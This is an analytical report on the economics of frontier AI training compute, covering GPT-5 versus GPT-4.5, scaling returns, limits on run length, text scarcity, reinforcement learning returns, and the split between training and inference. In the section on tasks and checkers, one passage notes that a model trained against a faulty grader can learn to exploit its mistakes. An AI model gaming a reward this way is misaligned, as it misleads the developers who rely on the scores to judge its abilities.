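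Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller run to a change in relative costs. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. From September 2024, new reinforcement learning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, so tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling pre-training would add $400 million for no greater benefit.

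Epoch estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could have applied them to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Either option would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

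OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run was smaller. This shows that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute than a larger final run, not that it had run out of profitable uses.

Epoch expected this advantage to be temporary. Once post-training makes up most of a run, tripling it costs almost as much as tripling the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless data or training tasks ran short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no published compute figure to test the prediction against.

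Most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors. A developer deciding whether to pay for the next record-sized run therefore had reason to doubt that it would produce the best model.

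### How much of recent progress came from size

AI capability has continued to rise quickly. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. As of September 2026, the trend was still linear.

It is impossible to say how much of this came from larger runs. In a reply about Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's makers said that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described training compute since 2024 as uncertain. They cite estimates that imply about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in compute. Larger runs would explain none of the 14 points if the best models' compute didn't grow, and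 about three-quarters if it grew fivefold a year, or half using the flatter slope from the Llama models.

Mertens and colleagues give the strongest case for larger training runs. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of methods shared across the industry, each developer's own methods, and differences between individual models. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5, compared with the 2.9 predicted from compute alone. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which offset part of the gain from compute.

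This estimate relies on a doubtful number. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used an outside guess of 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times the size of the largest run Epoch listed in July 2026. If the run was instead 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the predicted rise from compute is 2.2. Also using the flatter slope for large models reduces it to 1.3, about half the actual gain. When the researchers dropped all such guesses, size was still the largest influence, but this also removed large closed models from the sample.

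Their data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they can't explain the progress of 2026. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the score rose by 0.56 on the common scale, about a normal year's progress for the whole frontier, even though compute probably fell.

Size and method are also hard to separate because some improvements in method save more compute at larger sizes. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested helped equally at every size and together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

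Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured in logarithms, to the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scale. This figure is a long extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute, since their own models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

If the result holds for frontier models, a better method not only lowers the cost of training but also makes value rise more steeply with size for large runs. This strengthens the performance effect in Epoch AI's argument for a lasting rebound. A developer that stopped enlarging its runs would also miss the part of each new method's benefit that appears only at greater size. But GPT-5's methods produced gains first on a smaller model, so later improvements may not favour size even if past ones did.

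### Why developers can't simply train for longer

A developer could enlarge a run without buying more chips by running the same ones for longer. But if the run lasts too long, one that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the length at which this happens.

Imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. It buys chips on the day the run starts and keeps the same chips and methods until the end. Each month of waiting gives it more effective compute per dollar per day but leaves fewer days to use it. If what a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L ends with effective compute proportional to

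L × e^(−g × L)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. A run twice as long as that ends with 26% less effective compute.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest worthwhile run is 3.6 years if chips improve about 32% a year and methods don't improve. Their estimate fell to 1.2 years when they included improvements in methods, at a rate taken from computer vision. Epoch AI later assumed that chips improve 35% a year and language-model methods improve threefold a year. The rate g is then ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the limit is 8.6 months (confidence interval 6 to 14 months). Frontier runs may reach this limit around 2027.

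Faster progress shortens the limit on a run's length. At the recent 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the limit is eight months. If methods improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collected, it would be less than four and a half months. Progress that makes a large run cheaper therefore also gives developers a reason to finish it sooner, so more of any growth in its size has to come from using more chips at once.

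Developers can soften the limit by adding new chips during a run. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for this in a revision published in May 2026, which assumes that budgets grow but methods are fixed from the start. With their original growth rates, the limit is 10.2 months. Uncertainty and hardware failures favour shorter runs. A developer that rents a small part of a large cloud may do best to wait until close to its deadline and then use very many chips briefly.

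*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, uses data to challenge the model. A reply concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but defends a limit of about a year. Both considerations discourage long runs, which is more certain than the exact limit.

Training runs have long grown mainly by using more chips. Researchers trained the original Transformer in 2017 on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 for roughly two months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, adding chips to a run of limited length means moving more data every second, both within and between chips, which eventually limits how many can usefully work together. Epoch's analysis concerns runs beyond 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the largest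 known in July 2026. In smaller runs, a developer that finds chips at half the price can still use twice as many for the same number of months. The limit on a run's length therefore slows growth in its size, but cheaper chips can still make it larger.

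## Whether training data run short

Training a larger model usually requires more text. If there is plenty of text, a larger run can still be worthwhile despite diminishing returns, as long as compute is cheap enough. Without new text, a developer can use extra compute only to train a larger model or to repeat the same text, and beyond some point both can make the model worse. A developer wouldn't want a larger run that made the model worse, even if compute were free.

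### How much text a run needs

The Chinchilla experiments implied that a balanced run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Since pre-training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token,

compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × (tokens)^2

Twice as much text therefore supports a run with four times the compute. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 are enough for a balanced run of 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens if all its compute went to balanced pre-training.

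Many developers use more text per parameter because a smaller model costs less to serve to customers. At 100 tokens per parameter, a given amount of text supports a training run only a fifth as large as it would at 20.

### How much text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens support a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the largest known. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 FLOP because they expect the stock to be closer to 400 trillion tokens when developers use it up.

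The estimate starts from the web pages that Google indexes, which contain about 510 trillion tokens. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of that text without much harm to the model. That leaves about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens of usable text, which they raised to 300 trillion to allow for training on the same text several times. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, or 13 trillion to 52 trillion after the same cut.

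### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found in experiments that training for up to about four epochs, or passes through the same text, was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. Further epochs helped less and less. Adding computer code further doubled the usable data.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size that saw only new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about five epochs.

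Chai and Xiong then used these measurements to predict the best model for a fixed amount of text. With 500 million unique tokens, it had 164 million parameters and trained for 5.3 epochs; with a billion, it had 297 million and trained for 5.6. Within the range they studied, more compute made the model worse, however they divided it between size and epochs. The two runs take about 2.6 × 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, so in both cases the largest useful run is roughly 10 × (unique tokens)^2 FLOP.

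This is the best evidence that scarce text could cause a full break, but Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best recipe when a developer has only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, more epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss because the models overfitted, which means they memorised their training text instead of learning patterns that hold for other text. The remedy was a much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. For models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the loss then followed

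loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The loss never rises with size, but it can't fall below 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered this floor to 3.27. With all their methods combined, Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. Running many models for every answer would be expensive, but a single model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

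If the loss keeps falling towards a floor, cheaper compute still leads to larger runs. When customers pay in proportion to the reduction in loss, the elasticity of training compute with respect to its price is 1 / (1 + a) in magnitude, where a is now the exponent for model size alone. The Chinchilla estimate of 0.34 gives an elasticity of 0.75, and the 1.02 in Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 0.5 if the number of epochs stays fixed. Both are below one, so a fixed supply of text would partially break the link between cheaper compute and larger runs if developers can prevent overfitting, and fully break it if they can't.

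Villalobos and colleagues calculate that larger models trained on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more balanced compute, which increases model size and text together, before progress levelled off. Most of the gain comes early. On the Chinchilla formula, using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text is worth about six times as much balanced compute, and the next tenfold increase multiplies that by only about three. These figures are rough because the formula treats model size and text as separate influences. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the formula fits poorly once text repeats. The same paper finds that adding random input masking to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

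All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. If a fivefold saving in text also held for frontier models, it would allow a training run about 27 times larger, equivalent to about two more years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate.

### Synthetic text, video and private data

Developers can also have models write training text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens for the 20-trillion-token mix described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. A rephrased page adds few new facts, so it is probably more useful than a repeated page but less useful than a new one.

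*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text generated from a set of seed documents. They had the best factual accuracy among models of their size, despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. When asked about subjects the seed documents didn't cover, one of them declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. This suggests that synthetic text teaches models little beyond what its source documents contain.

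Repeated training on model output can make later output more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning also uses such checks. Smaller developers can also train on text from stronger models, which is not possible for a developer training the most capable model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, says that some of the model's training text came from stronger open-source models.

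Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. If these were as useful as text, adding them to the 510 trillion tokens of indexed text would increase the total about fourfold and the largest balanced run about 18-fold. Training runs growing fivefold a year would grow that much in less than two years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that images, video and audio will triple the available data. Its range for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, which would allow runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

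Social media and messaging services each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, most of which search engines can't reach. Using them would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues. But it would violate users' privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and competing companies control it. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

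### Whether good text is already scarce

The supply of text grows slowly. Kim and colleagues cite growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pre-training compute. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the true limiting factor and says good data is especially scarce for code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

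Existing text is also getting harder to access. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit receives about $60 million a year. Exame also cites industry reports that data account for up to 30% of the training cost of some advanced models. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck. Text has become more valuable, but by that test it is not yet the main constraint.

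*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection AI published in November, gives the most detailed evidence from a developer. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens but had only 13.7 trillion unique ones, so it used the average token 1.73 times. It used code 2.32 times and scientific and technical text 2.11 times. Reflection chose to repeat its best text even though the run was comparatively small. Pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the largest known run, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token.

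But two epochs are well within the range where repeating data does little harm. Reflection also used about 1,000 tokens for each active parameter, 50 times the Chinchilla ratio. The best ratio may be higher for a mixture-of-experts model, but a developer that was seriously short of text would probably have used more active parameters and less text. At Reflection's ratio, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would support a run of only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run, but developers could avoid that limit by making their models larger.

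Other developers also report relying on existing and synthetic data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron, Nvidia's open collection. None of the four developers mentioned here was training the largest models. The companies that do would run short first, but OpenAI and Google didn't disclose how much text they used to train GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra.

Developers can also get more from the same web text by selecting it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on pairings of open model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Part of the improvement from better data comes from discarding poor text, which leaves less to train on. The best code and technical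 text is therefore already scarce enough that developers repeat it, but there is little sign that a shortage of text overall has stopped anyone from training a larger model.

### When text would limit the largest run

The table shows when a balanced run would use the whole effective stock. It starts from a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 and counts all of that compute as pre-training. The slowest growth rate is for a developer that spends the same amount on each run while chips improve by 49% a year.

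| Effective stock of text | Largest balanced run | Runs grow fivefold a year | Runs grow threefold a year | Runs grow 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2027 | Early 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | End of 2028 | Early 2030 | 2036 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | Mid-2030 | 2032 | 2042 |

The central estimate at fivefold growth is close to Villalobos and colleagues' median of 2028. Data would run short sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that the datasets of large language models double every eight months, faster than balanced training requires. At that rate, a developer using 41 trillion tokens in mid-2026 would need 300 trillion by mid-2028. Data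 would also run short sooner if an undisclosed run has exceeded 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but later if that figure includes any reinforcement learning.

Developers could still do a larger training run than the balanced one that uses all the text once. If Chai and Xiong's rule held at the frontier, 100 trillion unique tokens would support a useful run of about 10^29 FLOP, which developers would reach in late 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year. With 50 trillion to 200 trillion unique tokens, they would reach the limit between the end of 2028 and the autumn of 2030. These dates are extrapolated from models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so they could be wrong by years.

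New sources and methods would probably postpone the limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each doubling of usable text adds about ten months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, and it describes the data problem as one that synthetic and multimodal data can overcome. If those runs were balanced pre-training, they would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the central estimate of the stock of text.

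A text shortage alone could therefore stop the growth of pre-training runs around 2029 or 2030 if budgets keep rising quickly and developers find no good substitute. If budgets stop rising and only cheaper chips make runs larger, a shortage is unlikely to stop that growth before the 2030s.

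## Whether reinforcement learning absorbs the cheaper compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) could keep training runs growing after good text becomes scarce, as Wiesner and colleagues expect, because the model writes most of what it trains on. Cheaper chips provide the compute, but useful tasks and reliable scores could turn out to be as limited as text.

### How RL uses compute

RL for a reasoning model repeats three steps, often thousands of times. The model writes many attempts at each task in a batch, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

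In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used batches of 48 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. If four of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25. The update pushes the model towards the four right attempts, each 0.75 above the average, and away from the twelve wrong ones, each 0.25 below it. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

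Each attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long, so repeated attempts at 48 short problems could produce 11 million tokens of training material in one step. Khatri and colleagues scaled up their runs by training repeatedly on the same 53,000 problems. The supply of human text therefore matters much less than in pre-training.

Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into writing the model's attempts at tasks. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that writing attempts took 72% of the time for maths tasks, scoring them 5% and updating the model 23%. For programming tasks, the shares were 66%, 13% and 21%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that writing took at least half the time even for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model writes one token at a time, and its speed depends mainly on how fast chips can read its parameters and stored context from memory (*SortedRL*, 2026).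 Developers also can't keep reusing old attempts, because each update changes the model (survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026).

The shares are very different when measured in FLOP. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP if the model learns from every attempt. By the maths figures above, chips do arithmetic about a ninth as fast while writing as while updating the model. A FLOP of RL therefore costs more than a FLOP of pre-training on the same chip, and faster memory can make RL cheaper even if the chip's peak speed stays the same.

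### How large RL has become

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for all post-training, or 0.2% as much. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, RL took 100,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues calculate as 3.75% of pre-training. By December 2025, DeepSeek was using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

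Outsiders know much less about the companies that train the largest models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) infers from an OpenAI chart that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, released four months earlier. The chart gave no absolute amounts. Epoch also estimated that R1's RL used about 20% as much compute as its pre-training, several times the share later reported for R1-Zero, so outside estimates like these can be far off.

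In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute was as large as its pre-training compute. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

Disclosures from 2026 give little more detail. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but it did not say how much of that run was RL. In August, OpenAI mentioned its "largest planned frontier RL run", which it had paused for safety reasons. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but did not disclose its size.

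### Why the fast growth can happen only once

RL could grow tenfold within months because it started so small. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Cheaper compute can't explain such fast growth, because even at the recent rate of 49% a year, chips would have improved by only about 14% in the four months between o1 and o3.

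Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and one unit on RL, then increases RL tenfold with each generation while pre-training stays the same.

| Generation | RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 101 | |
| First | 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| Second | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| Third | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

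The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to a training run's total compute, but after a second, RL uses as much compute as pre-training. Epoch expected RL to reach this point within about a year, after which its compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

Going from the second generation to the third would take about a year if total training compute grew fivefold a year, but more than four years for a developer with a flat budget whose chips improved by 49% a year.

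The table also shows that the catch-up adds little to the size of a run. Raising RL compute from almost nothing to the level of pre-training doubles the total, which equals about five months of growth at the fivefold annual rate. Any further effect on the largest run depends on whether developers still find RL worthwhile at its full cost.

### What more RL buys

Khatri and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on maths problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were right, on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

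gain in pass rate = largest possible gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where C is the RL compute used so far, M is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 in one set of their runs. With that value, the model has 50% of the possible gain at M, 80% at twice M, 94% at four times M and 99% at ten times M. Another tenfold increase could add only the last 1%.

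In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results over the next 50,000. That is a small run by frontier standards, since the GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra run for a combined 100,000 GPU-hours in about one hour.

On this curve, demand for RL compute responds weakly to price. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap is proportional to C^(−B). If customers pay in proportion to the pass rate, the same calculation as for pre-training gives a price elasticity of 1/(1 + B), which is about a third when B is 2. At that elasticity, when the price of compute halves, the developer makes the RL run only 26% larger and spends 37% less on it.

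But the curve describes one model and one set of problems, and the developer can change both. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by letting the model write longer attempts and using larger batches. With one of their recipes, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from a 52% pass rate to 61%. A larger Llama 4 model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. RL is therefore partly a complement to pre-training, since a bigger pre-trained model makes the same amount of RL more productive.

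More recent data don't settle whether a ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) finds that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit its results well. If the straight line is right, the elasticity is one instead of a third. For one programming test, the fitted midpoint of the S-curve was more than a million GPU-hours, so the curve's ceiling is mostly guesswork.

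Ord argues from OpenAI's charts that increasing RL compute improves models slowly. On a hard maths test, using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. RL compute raised the score only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the same rise would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord combines this with estimates that 100 times as much pre-training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. An improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a million times as much RL compute.

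If Ord is right, ten times as much RL helps about as much as 2.2 times as much pre-training. For a developer that spends equally on both, the extra RL would make training 5.5 times as expensive, while the extra pre-training would make it only 1.6 times as expensive. The developer should therefore enlarge pre-training first, as long as it has enough text to train on.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. RL methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues developed a recipe with more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. If the slope at the frontier has doubled, ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as 4.6 times as much pre-training, and that much pre-training would raise the cost of training 2.8-fold. Pre-training would still be the cheaper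 way to improve the model, but by a much smaller margin.

A developer could also use these numbers to divide its training compute between RL and pre-training. If each tenfold increase in RL compute keeps adding a fixed amount of capability, and the same holds for pre-training, the best split is in proportion to those two amounts. RL should get about a quarter of the total on Ord's figures, 40% if RL's slope has doubled, and half if a tenfold increase in RL is worth as much as one in pre-training. In all three cases, RL and pre-training grow together as compute gets cheaper, and RL does no more than pre-training does to make the total grow faster.

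### Why RL learns slowly

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord attributes RL's poor returns to how little information the model gains per token. In pre-training, the model finds out after every token whether its prediction was right, and gains up to about three bits each time. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, it gains at most one bit from an entire attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and about a millionth of a bit per token for an agent's attempt at a long task, which may take a million tokens.

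Most attempts provide even less than one bit. A score is most informative when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a score provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. *Bits per sample* argues that discussions of how much compute RL needs overlook this loss of information, which comes on top of the compute needed to produce each attempt.

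Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a careless online comment. A checker that gives partial credit can also provide more information. Ord's best guess is that RL can make a model very good at the tasks it practises, but that these gains carry over to other subjects less than the gains from pre-training do. That would affect demand for compute, because a developer would have to pay for RL in one field after another to get the broad improvement that a larger pre-training run used to bring.

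### Tasks, checkers and time

As a model improves, fewer of its training problems remain useful. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by permanently dropping any problem that the model solved in at least 90% of attempts. To keep learning, the model needs new problems that are hard but solvable. Epoch warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough of them.

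DeepSeek addressed this shortage by generating tasks automatically. For V3.2, it created more than 1,800 environments (simulated settings where an agent can use tools) and 85,000 complex prompts. This shows that tasks needn't come from human writers, but it doesn't show whether generated tasks would stay useful at a hundred times the scale.

Checking an attempt takes little compute when software can compare the answer with a known one or run a test. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the time spent on checking as negligible. For general tasks, such as writing, DeepSeek had a model grade the attempts against criteria specific to each prompt. Wiesner and colleagues see such graders as a way to do RL at large scale without human judges. But when a grader makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, and spending more compute on RL then makes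 the problem worse.

Developers publish little about what tasks and checkers cost. Epoch found no information on the research cost of choosing problems and scoring methods, even from relatively open companies. If RL needs tasks in fixed proportion to compute, the cost of tasks reduces how much developers expand RL when chips get cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on tasks. Halving the price of compute cuts the total by 35%, and tasks then make up 46% of it. Halving the price again cuts the new total by 27%. Each halving saves a smaller share of the total than the one before, unless tasks get cheaper too.

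Time also limits reinforcement learning, because the model has to finish all or most of a batch before it can learn from the results, and the slowest attempts hold up the rest. *SortedRL* reports that generating one batch of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At that pace, the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, which lasted 7,400 steps, would take 11 to 15 weeks. Letting the model start new attempts while it is still learning from earlier ones reduces the waiting. Extra chips can add attempts to each batch, but they can't make one long attempt finish much sooner. If agents practise tasks that take hours, a run of several months has room for far fewer steps.

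### What this does to the largest run

RL has probably delayed the point at which the largest training runs stop growing, but there is only weak evidence that it can keep raising demand for compute indefinitely. At first it reduced the need for compute, because its early gains took little compute and helped OpenAI build GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. Now that RL is no longer a small part of training, it gives developers who are short of text a use for cheaper chips, though its returns look lower than those of pre-training. OpenAI still plans a record RL run, which suggests that it considers those returns worth paying for. To keep demand growing for many years, developers would need a supply of harder tasks that grows with their compute, and customers willing to pay for what models learn from those tasks.

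RL also makes it harder to decide what counts as one run. DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in six fields, trained V3.2 on their output, and then trained V3.2 itself with RL. OpenAI's delayed RL run was for future versions of Astra, so those versions may share most of their pre-training with the released model.

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and then produces three successive versions of the model, each with another 2 × 10^26 FLOP of RL on top of the last. If every stage counts as a separate run, the largest is still the pre-training run, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each version counts with all the compute that went into it, the third is a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who sees only how the developer uses its chips could also miss much of the RL, because generating practice attempts involves the same computation as generating answers for customers.

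## How compute is divided between training, experiments and serving customers

A chip can't train a new model and answer customers' questions at the same time. Even a developer with plenty of money, enough data and good returns to scale may decide against a larger training run because its chips could do other, more valuable work.

### Where the saving goes

A developer gets the most from its chips by using each extra chip-hour where it adds the most value. When compute gets cheaper, the developer can afford more chip-hours, but it might not use any of them for training. If many paying customers are waiting and the next model isn't urgent, it may use all of them to serve customers.

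Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, including 30% on its largest training run. The price of compute then falls by a third, so the same budget buys 1.5 times as much. If the largest run's share of the budget drops to 20%, the lower price doesn't make the run any larger, because 20% of 1.5 equals 30% of 1. Spending on the run falls from $3 billion to $2 billion, and the compute available for everything else rises by 71%.

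The training run's share of compute would have to keep falling for the run to stay the same size. At the recent rate of chip improvement, a developer with a flat budget would have to cut that share from 30% to 20% in the first year, 13% in the second and 9% in the third. If the budget also tripled every year, the share would have to fall to about 7% in the first year.

### How training and inference can replace each other

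A developer can also choose how much computing a model uses for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied how far several techniques let developers use less computing in training and more in answering, or the reverse, without changing the model's performance.

Developers can reduce the compute needed to serve customers by training a smaller model on more text. Under the Chinchilla formula, using up to 16 times as much compute for training can cut the compute needed for each answer to about a fifth. An increase that large saves compute overall if serving customers would otherwise take more than about 19 times the original training compute. Smaller increases save compute at lower levels of use. Heavy use can therefore justify a larger training run for a smaller model. But the 16-fold increase requires about 80 times as much text.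 For a balanced run as large as the biggest one known, that would be more than ten times the estimated stock of public human text.

Pruning, which removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest, also reduces the compute needed for inference. In the largest image models tested, it cut inference compute by a factor of ten but required about five times the training compute. Epoch AI lists distillation as another way to use more compute in training and less in inference.

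A developer can also do the opposite and use less compute in training, then have the model write many answers and keep the best. With AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems, using about 30 times as much compute for inference had the same effect as using ten times as much for training. Where software can check answers with little compute, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. This tradeoff can disappear, as it did in the board game Hex when the model approached perfect play. These results predate reasoning models, which have made longer thinking useful for many more tasks.

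Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out what such exchanges imply for a developer's budget. Suppose ten times as much training lets a model do equally well with a tenth of the inference. A developer that uses one unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then use ten for each, and save four-fifths of the total. In general, if α tenfold cuts in inference cost β tenfold increases in training, the cheapest division is

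training's share = α / (α + β)

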